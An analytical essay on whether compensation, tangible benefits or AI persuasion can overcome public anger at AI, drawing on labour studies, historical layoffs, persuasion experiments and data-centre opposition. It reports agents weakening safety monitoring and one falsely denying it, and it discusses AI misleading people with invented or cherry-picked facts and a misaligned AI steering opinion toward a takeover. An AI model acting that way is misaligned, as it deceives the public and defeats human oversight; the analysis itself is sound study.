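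The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of firms not using it. According to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, 8 per cent of workers knew of AI-related cuts at their own firm, but 16 per cent seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year. At least half of the workers who feared this therefore knew of no such cuts where they worked. Much of the present anger seems to be about losses that people expect. A government can't compensate people for jobs they still have, so it has to promise compensation and be believed.

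Some of the first people to lose out are hard to compensate. Among employers who said AI had played a part in staff cuts, 47 per cent said inexperienced workers had suffered more, and 9 per cent said experienced workers had. Of the firms that shrank because of automation, 38 per cent did so only by pausing hiring. A graduate who is never hired gets no severance pay, may not qualify for unemployment benefits, and cannot say which firm would have hired them. This may be one reason concern about AI has risen among young Americans.

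Mass displacement is still a forecast. IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) reports that Goldman expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of US workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 1.5 million a year, but Goldman warns that a recession could bring many of the losses forward. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that since 2025, people who probably lost their jobs to AI have searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers and have been about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Goldman inferred who these people were from their occupations, their industries and whether their positions had been eliminated, because the survey data didn't show whether AI was the cause.

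### Machines, riots and votes

Job losses to machines have led to riots before. *Rage against the Machines* (2020), by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, studies the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Threshing by hand had given the labourers much of their winter work. Parishes with the machines had more riots, but farmers might have bought machines because their labourers were already troublesome. To rule this out, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil. Heavy soils suited the crops that made a threshing machine worth buying, and soil type has no obvious direct effect on unrest. Parishes with heavier soil had more machines and more unrest, so the machines were probably an important cause.

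They also found less rioting where labourers could get other work. Labourers rioted in many southern parishes even though poor relief already topped up their incomes. That relief was meagre, so this doesn't show that generous payments would have failed, but the evidence suggests that people who had lost jobs greatly valued new ones.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied individual voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. They estimated exposure from the work each person would probably have done before the robots came, how easily robots could do that work, and how fast the country was installing them. A measure based on current jobs would count a man as safe from robots if he would once have been a welder but now drives a delivery van. The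 link remained after the researchers accounted for other causes of radical-right support, such as hostility to immigrants.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found no such link for AI. Julian Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. The analysis of voting covered 5,295 workers, split into four types by what they valued about work. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them, by one standard deviation, had odds of supporting a right-wing or populist party that were between 9 per cent lower and 11 per cent higher, depending on the type. Chance could explain all of these differences.

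The two results are compatible. The European study measured exposure to robots that had already arrived, while Jacobs measured people's beliefs about the next ten years. The threatened workers also differ. In Jacobs's survey, 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers, and graduates were already less likely to vote for populists. White-collar workers who fear for their jobs might therefore become angry without supporting the radical right.

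### Aid for people who lose their jobs

The best evidence that compensation reduces political backlash comes from American workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. A federal programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance, which stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, offered retraining and income support to workers if the government certified that trade had caused their job losses. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit compared layoffs at individual plants with changes in the president's share of the vote. Local job losses reduced that share more when foreign competition caused them, especially when companies had moved the work abroad. But between 2000 and 2004, the reduction was smaller in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers for aid.

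The aid reduced the damage without eliminating it, and other factors may explain part of the reduction. Areas where more workers were certified might also have had stronger unions or more helpful officials. Margalit's first finding is more worrying for AI companies. It may have arisen because foreign competition gave voters somebody to blame. If so, voters may treat a job lost to a chatbot more like one that moved to Mexico than like one lost in a slow year, since AI companies are conspicuous and widely disliked.

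Jane Gingrich's *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019) examined whether workers exposed to automation were less likely to vote for populists where the state did more to help them. According to Jacobs's summary, generous welfare and income transfers did little to moderate the backlash.

The difference may arise because the American aid went to particular people and came with official recognition of why they had lost their jobs. A good public health service helps a former machinist, but without any acknowledgement that something was taken from him. The findings also concern different outcomes, since a voter can forgive a president and still be drawn to populists later. If the recognition is what helped, a scheme for workers displaced by AI could achieve more than a larger increase in general benefits. But somebody would have to decide who qualified. Goldman's economists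 had to guess which workers AI had displaced, and a graduate who was never hired would have no evidence to give an official.

Aid can at least get people back to work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of wage insurance under the same trade programme. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. It shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself. These economic results don't show whether the workers became less angry. Wage insurance also works only if there is another job to take.

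### What a salary doesn't replace

Money may fail to calm people because they have lost status as well as income. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer argued that workers in routine jobs turn to right-wing populists more because their standing is falling relative to other groups than because of acute hardship. A redundancy scheme would pay nothing to a bank clerk who keeps the same job and salary for twenty years while the job loses status.

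Jacobs sets out the problem as an equation. The payment that would leave a worker equally happy without the job is:

T\* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

*M* is the worker's salary. *N_W* is the value of everything else the job provides, such as purpose, companionship and status, and *N_NW* is how much of this the worker would have without the job. Dividing the difference between the two by *α*, the value of an extra dollar to the worker, converts it into dollars. Suppose one of the town's clerks earns $50,000 a year and gets purpose and companionship worth another $10,000 from the job. If volunteering and friends would provide $4,000 worth of the same things, the clerk would need $56,000 a year to be as happy as before, which is $6,000 more than the salary.

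Under the equation, a government could close the gap by paying the extra $6,000, or somebody could make life outside work better. *AI 2027* relies on both, with its luxurious basic income and extraordinary entertainment. Some people would need less than their salary as compensation, because they would rather be at home.

Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit voluntarily, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising to 120 per cent. A slight majority would have quit for 80 per cent, and about three-quarters for their full salary. This is better news for *AI 2027* than one might expect from the literature on status. But 20 per cent refused even 120 per cent, and this share was about the same among low and high earners. Workers also differed according to what they mainly valued about their jobs:

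| What the worker mainly values | Share of classified workers | Median income needed to quit, as a share of salary | Refused even 120% | Plans if out of work on a basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and learning | 33% | 90% | 23% | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 79% would choose leisure or travel |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% would volunteer or care for others |
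| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% would seek paid work or start a business |

Workers who cared most about status required the least compensation for losing their jobs, which doesn't fit well with the theory that money can't make up for lost status. Their plans suggest this may be because many seem to see a guaranteed income as a chance to find a better position or start a company. That works only while there are better positions to find, and in the *AI 2027* scenario hardly any real jobs are left by late 2029. These workers might accept the money quickly and become angry later, when they found no better position to move to.

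The survey probably makes compensation look easier than it would be. Jacobs asked about quitting by choice, and someone who would happily resign for $50,000 a year may still resent being fired with the same sum. People also had to imagine a guaranteed income, whereas a real government could cut it after the next election. Finally, they considered quitting while the rest of society stayed the same. If a whole town stopped working at once, people would have more time to see their former colleagues and being out of work might carry less stigma, but the overall effect on the results isn't obvious.

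Jacobs's results on political attitudes don't fit either theory neatly. Workers who mainly cared about pay started out the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, so money matters. But people who expected AI to replace them personally were, if anything, less pessimistic. People were more pessimistic if they believed AI would damage jobs across their industry, and this link was stronger among those who valued purpose, community or status. A single survey can't show whether fear of AI caused the pessimism or whether gloomy people feared everything more. But if people care about what happens to their whole profession, paying each of them separately may not address all of their grievance.

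### China's state-sector layoffs

China has already tried compensating millions of displaced workers during a boom. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how the government had decided by 1997 to let many loss-making state enterprises shrink or collapse. More than 24 million people had lost their jobs in the state sector by the end of 1999. In each of the worst years, 7 to 9 million people were laid off. That is several times the 1.5 million that Goldman's forecast implies for the United States, though China is a much larger country. The layoffs fell hardest on the industrial northeast. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Over roughly the same decade, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold.

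In 1998 the government set up re-employment centres that offered living allowances, basic social security and training. It also gave tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers, and in 1999 it guaranteed city residents a minimum income. But the funds were often too small or never arrived. One local official embezzled 556 workers' subsidies. The new jobs mostly went to young migrants and graduates, while most of the people who needed them were in their forties and fifties.

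A capable AI administrator could have fixed some of this by sending the money straight to the workers and noticing where it went missing. The losses other than money would have been harder to fix. The *danwei*, or work unit, that employed a state worker also provided housing, medical care, childcare and often a spouse. After hearing for decades that they were the masters of the nation, workers learned that they were surplus. In Jacobs's terms, *N_W* was enormous and *N_NW* was close to nothing.

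In the spring of 2002, tens of thousands of workers demonstrated in the northeastern Chinese cities of Liaoyang and Daqing (Human Rights Watch, *Paying the Price*, 2002). Liaoyang's workers wanted unpaid wages and accused managers of corruption. Many of the Daqing oil workers had already accepted lump-sum severance, which kept them from protesting until they concluded that the terms had got worse and the deal was no longer fair.

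The authorities contained the protests with money and force. In Liaoyang, they paid workers some of what they were owed and jailed two of the leaders. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, in *Against the Law* (2007), calls such protests "cellular" because workers usually made demands of their own factory or city and did not join up across the country. Their identity came from their work unit, which also separated them from workers elsewhere. Protesters who lose their jobs to a few AI companies would have more obvious common targets.

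Many laid-off workers also blamed themselves or their neighbours. Asterisk reports a widespread belief that only lazy or useless people had lost their jobs. Official talk of self-improvement encouraged this belief, and seeing others get rich made it easier to accept.

The layoffs went ahead, and the Communist Party stayed in power. This supports the view that a government can push through enormous job losses without a successful revolt, but not the view that the workers were content. *Asterisk* describes suicides and families destroyed by poverty. The case is therefore closer to a takeover without consent than to one that relies on prosperity. The outcome also depended on the state's power to censor the news and jail organisers, and on citizens being unable to vote the government out.

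### What economists and the public want

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists and 401 members of the American public about policies for AI's effects on the economy, between October 2025 and February 2026. Both groups liked retraining best, but they disagreed sharply about guaranteed jobs:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining support of up to $25,000 a year for two years | 72% | 79% |
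| Unemployment insurance at 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62% | 64% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37% | 48% |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 14% | 57% |

More of the public supported the job guarantee than the basic income, as one would expect if people wanted a role as well as money. But a 15 per cent sales tax would have funded the basic income, against 0.5 per cent for the job guarantee, so some people may have preferred the job guarantee because it was cheaper.

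None of these policies comes close to what *AI 2027* describes. For someone on about $60,000, roughly the US median for full-time workers, the basic income would replace 20 per cent of their salary, while the lowest offer in Jacobs's survey was 60 per cent. The unemployment insurance would come much closer, but it would run out after a year and a half. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* still prefers unemployment insurance, because it already exists in all 50 states, while a basic income would need a huge budget and a new system to run it. That difference matters if job losses come quickly. Retraining is more vulnerable to rapid change, since AI might learn the new job before the worker does. In ANI's *OECD Economist Says AI Is Not Eliminating Jobs on a Global Scale*, OECD economist Stijn Broecke sees no broad job losses yet but worries that fast adoption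 is already straining retraining and employment services.

The economists in the survey thought that if AI progressed rapidly, the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of this decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They gave the basic income and the job guarantee less than a 1 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Some respondents expected rapid AI progress to eventually make such programmes inevitable, and others thought that politicians would not act until AI had caused more disruption. If the second group is right, the first people to lose their jobs will get angry before they are compensated, and politicians may compensate them only because of that anger.

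## Can benefits or persuasion overcome distrust and conspiracy belief?

People who think an AI company is hiding something may give it no credit for anything it does, including paying them. Winning them over would require either benefits so obvious that their distrust fades or someone who can talk them out of their suspicions. Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of the first possibility because they were a new technology that arrived quickly, helped an enormous number of people and met a lot of suspicion.

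### Vaccines that saved millions of lives

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries in their first year. They fitted a model of viral transmission to each country's reported deaths, then calculated how many more people would have died without vaccines. But hardly anyone can tell whether they are one of the 14.4 million. A vaccinated person who had a mild case might have been fine anyway, and may well remember feeling ill after the injection. The woman in the invented town whose tumour the AI found early has much better evidence that it helped her.

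In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna made against Covid-19. The projects were worth nearly $500 million, and the department said it would start no new ones, according to ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025). In May it had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines didn't protect people effectively. The vaccine scientist Paul Offit, quoted in AJMC's *RFK Jr axes $500 million in funding for mRNA vaccine development*, called the decision "just wrong" and said it relied on false claims about safety.

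Saving millions of lives therefore didn't protect the technology from hostile officials less than four years later. The cuts are weak evidence of what most Americans thought, since a few people in government could make them. They are still a problem for the prosperity argument, because an AI could win over most of the public and still lose its funding or permits. Distrustful people can also do damage without holding office. A tiny minority burned British phone masts in 2020, even though most of them presumably used mobile phones.

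The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI in one respect. Cancelling vaccine research takes away something nobody has used yet, so few people notice the loss. If the town closed its AI clinic, the six-week wait would soon return and everyone would know why. Residents who distrusted the system might still vote to keep it because they needed medical care. People's dependence on AI could protect it better than their gratitude does, even if they never change their minds about the company.

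### Conspiracy theories about data centres

One of the most prominent conspiracy theories in the American dispute over data centres, spread by supporters of the projects, is that China is paying local activists to oppose them. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found the idea spreading among wealthy technology investors despite a lack of evidence. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that foreign money was behind some of it. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, claimed on Fox News to have found two "cells" working for the Chinese government, a nonprofit and a consultancy that he named.

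O'Leary later admitted he had no evidence for this and now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*. Richards points out that such claims are attractive anyway because people can dismiss dissent more easily once they link it to a foreign power. An AI company, or a misaligned AI, would benefit if the public came to see every critic as a Chinese agent.

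But China has interfered in the debate. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run by a Chinese firm with provincial government clients, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. The operators posed as Americans and complained about electricity prices. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, said that the debate already existed and that there was no sign the operation had succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* reports another network, in which some accounts made claims about data centres and the power grid. This interference doesn't explain the opposition, since a Gallup poll cited by KERA News found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. They have ordinary reasons to do so, and Tom's Hardware's *Kevin O'Leary claims Chinese propaganda is to blame for anti-datacenter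 backlash* gives the examples of higher power prices and pressure on drinking water.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that public anger at AI mixes justified criticism with moral panic, meaning outrage far greater than the actual harm. Part of the problem is that "AI" can mean many different things. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on chatbots' water use, which have little to do with each other.

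Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that talk of AI catastrophe works as marketing for AI companies, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. This may be true of some executives' warnings, but it doesn't explain why someone like Geoffrey Hinton would leave a job at Google to give the same warning. A warning that works as marketing can also be correct, so someone who dismissed every such warning as advertising would ignore true ones too.

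### When the suspicious are right

Some distrust of AI is based on companies' own disclosures. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases later that month in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

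A resident who doesn't believe any conspiracy theory could read about these cases and reasonably object to letting the clinic's system hire contractors without a human signature, even if the system had never made a mistake. The cases show that an AI can undermine the checks on it and give a false account afterwards. An AI with a secret plan to take power would need to do both, though the cases don't show that any AI has such a plan.

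A true warning about a secret AI takeover would sound like a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) defines a conspiracy theory as a claim that two or more actors have secretly coordinated to achieve something of public interest. The claim "Copies of the clinic's AI are secretly working together to gain power" fits this definition, and it could be true in a gradual takeover by a misaligned AI.

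Dismissing such claims is usually sensible. When the researchers fact-checked the conspiracy theories their participants named, they rated 91 per cent as false and only 2 per cent as true. Suppose people make 1,000 accusations of secret plotting by AI systems, and 2 per cent of these are also true. Someone who dismisses them all will be right 98 per cent of the time but will miss all 20 real plots. Believing them all would mean raising 980 false alarms, and other people would probably stop listening long before the end. People ignore the warnings about Agent-5 in *AI 2027* for this reason.

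A better approach is to ask what an investigator would find by checking each accusation. O'Leary's claim named two organisations, so reporters could ask for evidence, and there was none. An accusation that an AI had altered particular payroll records would be similarly easy to check. It is much harder to check the claim that a well-behaved AI is waiting for a chance to seize power.

The researchers used an AI system to fact-check the conspiracy theories, which is reasonable for a subject like the moon landing. But if AI systems are accused of deceiving people, investigators would need some evidence that didn't come from those systems. People who distrust AI would be right to insist on this, though many of them might then reject the evidence if it cleared the AI.

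### How far AI can change people's minds

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it and their reasons for believing it, then had an AI chatbot argue against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, according to SuchScience's *New study finds that short dialogues with AI chatbots*. Many psychologists had previously thought that facts do little to change such people's minds.

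Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the test with 2,193 Americans to find out why it works. In one experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who had talked to the AI about something unrelated. Among those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23 per cent leaned against it afterwards. In another experiment, belief fell by 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, compared with 10.9 points without that instruction.

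People needn't trust an AI to be moved by its facts, which would help an AI that faces a suspicious public. Participants who trusted AI much less than average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points relative to the control group. The method also seems to work on breaking news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applied it to theories about an assassination attempt as they emerged. A company could try it the morning after a leak like the one in *AI 2027*.

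But an AI can also invent the facts. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants' trust in AI rose more when the AI had argued for the theory.

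The standard version of GPT-4o was nearly as good at spreading conspiracy theories, raising belief by 11.9 points. Instructing it to use only accurate information cut this to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it argued for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. Developers can therefore make an AI much less likely to mislead people, but this offers little protection if the AI is misaligned and they don't know it.

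The researchers didn't test whether an AI could talk people out of a conspiracy theory that was true. But if people can't tell an AI's real evidence from evidence it made up, it probably could, which would be very useful to an AI with something to hide. Corrections might limit the damage. When the AI admitted that it had misled people and went through its false claims, their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In a real takeover, somebody other than the AI would have to know the truth and get people to listen.

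### Persuading people about politics

Political persuasion works in much the same way. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors had 19 AI models discuss more than 700 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that arguments full of facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but became less accurate as the models added more information. Marketplace's *Can an AI chatbot change your political beliefs?* (2025) reports that some chatbots were 40 to 50 per cent more effective than a static message, and that the changes in people's views often lasted for weeks.

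Lin and co-authors (2025) tested chatbots on voters' opinions of election candidates. Myers and Rosenbluth reported in the New York Times that a brief conversation with a chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. This effect is smaller than it sounds, because such advertisements usually change very few people's minds.

AI is also more persuasive than people who are very good at arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included debating champions, who could choose their issues, prepare in advance and win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat about something non-political:

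| Persuader | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when the AI was making things up.

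Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is a problem for an AI that needs to stay popular for years, unless it can keep talking to people. Chatbots that people use every week may be able to do that, but the study didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

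The AI also has to get people to talk to it. The study's participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Suppose the company in the invented town persuaded one resident in ten to have such a conversation about the clinic's contract, and it worked as well as in the study. Average support across the town would rise by about 1.3 points that day, but only about 0.2 points of that gain would remain ten months later. The angriest residents would probably be among those who didn't take part.

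Researchers who ran an experiment on these conversations have similar doubts. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, they say they are impressed by how far ChatGPT could shift strongly held beliefs. But they think it is too optimistic to imagine a single conversation changing the minds of people they know who cling to false beliefs.

### Persuading people to act, or not to

AI can influence people's actions as well as their opinions, which matters because a shift in opinion may not change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation made people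 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

However, the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who hadn't supported the cause, but it mostly got signatures from people who already had.

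This result may favour AI's opponents. Many people dislike AI but do nothing about it, and an AI tool that was good at getting supporters to sign petitions could help campaigners reach them. But the campaigners would need a model that would produce arguments against AI companies, and those companies decide what most of the best models will argue for.

A misaligned AI would usually want angry people to stay at home, but none of these experiments tried to persuade people not to sign a petition or attend a protest. Dissuading them might be easy, since doing nothing takes no effort, or it might make them suspicious. Signing a petition is also much less demanding than going on strike or giving up a job, so evidence that AI can get people to sign doesn't show that it could get them to strike or quit, or talk them out of doing so.

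### When somebody argues back

Outside experiments, opponents can warn people about an AI that is trying to persuade them, and even a short warning can make it less convincing. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. This reduced the persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Of these participants, 22 per cent completely reversed their view, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning.

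The warned participants wrote more and argued more with the AI. They were also less supportive of politicians using AI to research policy, which suggests that attacks on an AI's neutrality could weaken its influence over government as well as over voters. Still, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. An actual campaign against AI could repeat its warnings for months and answer the AI's arguments in detail, which might reduce the effect much further, although the AI could also respond to the campaign.

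Telling people what the AI is trying to do seems to help them resist it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the UK, found that a chatbot was less persuasive if people knew it intended to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been shown to help, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues.

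This is similar to a disagreement between Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, both poker players, on a podcast about *AI 2027*. Silver doubted that AI could manipulate people effectively, since good poker players learn not to let opponents manipulate them. Konnikova replied that resisting manipulation is easy in poker, where everyone knows the other players are trying to deceive them, but that in the rest of life people have to stay open to offers that might benefit both sides. The experiments mostly support Konnikova. People who use an AI for medical advice and tax returns can't assume that everything it tells them is meant to deceive them.

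Persuasion might also backfire on the people who matter most, those with extreme views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a study of 336 people, participants with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views could become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. The study was small and this finding is exploratory. If it holds up, an AI could win over most of the town and still leave a few dozen residents angrier than before, which is enough people to disrupt a council meeting.

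### Can AI persuade people about AI?

Most of this research concerns subjects in which an AI has no obvious stake. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI can persuade people about AI. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with AI models, and 34 of the 65 proposals concerned chatbots, including how human-like they should be and whether they should cite sources. Of the people who discussed these proposals, 43.8 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. On average, a person's answers moved by 1.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

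The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, and people's views tended to move in the same direction as at earlier events where citizens discussed the proposals with each other and questioned experts, so the models may mostly have been informing them. That is reassuring about these models, but it also means an AI can influence opinions about AI without seeming to campaign. But the proposals were about chatbot design, and a person who changes their mind about that may feel just as strongly as before about AI running the council.

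An earlier study found that a good first impression of a chatbot didn't change how people felt about AI in general. For *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues gave some of their 220 participants a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never used one. The conversation affected only some narrower attitudes. Today's models are far more capable, but the rise in chatbot use since then hasn't made Americans less concerned about AI either.

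Opponents would also have an easy reply to an AI that argued for its own power, because everyone could see that it stood to gain. If the clinic's system wrote to residents to explain why it no longer needed a human signature, the clerks could point out that the letter came from the system itself. The system might do better to help write a speech in which the mayor made the case.

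## Does public anger turn into limits that hold?

Americans who dislike AI have had most of their success opposing data centres. A company can train a new model without asking the public, but it can't hide a data centre, which needs land, water and a connection to the power grid. Residents can object at planning meetings, which are run by officials who need their votes.

### From planning meetings to gunshots

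Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 projects, worth about $156 billion, in 2025. Local backlash led to a record 20 cancellations in the first three months of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished that May. By August, protests had stopped nearly $100 billion worth of projects, according to an Economist editorial that Mint also republished. That is less than Data Center Watch's figure for 2025 alone, presumably because the 2025 figure includes delayed projects, many of which can still go ahead.

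Politicians quickly noticed the anger over data centres. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) names data centres as a factor in the party's victories in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in November 2025. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre a week earlier. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that the small city of Port Washington voted by about two to one in April 2026 to restrict future data centres. The city already had a large project, and a weakness of these votes is that they often come after the first project is in place.

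A few people turned to violence. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and made threats at OpenAI's headquarters. A few days earlier, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data centre. Gibson found a note under the doormat that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

The Wall Street Journal credits the blocked projects to community groups, which use peaceful methods. Thousands of people wrote to regulators to complain about the cost of powering data centres, and about 360,000 joined Facebook groups against them. Violence might still have an effect that nobody can measure, if officials in other cities decide, without saying so publicly, that approving a data centre isn't worth the risk.

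### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

On the day of the congressional elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to the CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one. Other trackers list 45 or 46 measures, but also show the industry losing almost everywhere.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the rejections to anger over utility costs and pollution. Mother Jones' version of the article, *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. It also quotes a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the industry gained very little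 from its spending.

Many of the winning measures were weaker than the bans or halts to construction that Mother Jones describes. In Ohio, which had about half of the measures, Urbana, Hubbard, Piqua and other towns approved outright bans, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Others only require public approval before a project goes ahead, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, and some were only advisory. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters decided not to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

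A ban also has no effect in a town where nobody planned to build. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That equals about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts companies expected to bring online by 2027. Data Center Watch's much larger count isn't limited to formal bans, and a company may drop a project because of angry residents long before a ban passes.

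State governments can do more. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had earlier welcomed data centres, froze new grid connections for them. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that companies had asked for more than five times the grid's record peak demand, so Abbott had reasons other than public anger. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned partly on a moratorium. Roughly a quarter of the American data centre capacity due by 2030 is in Texas, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The morning after the elections, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of the country's planned expansion.

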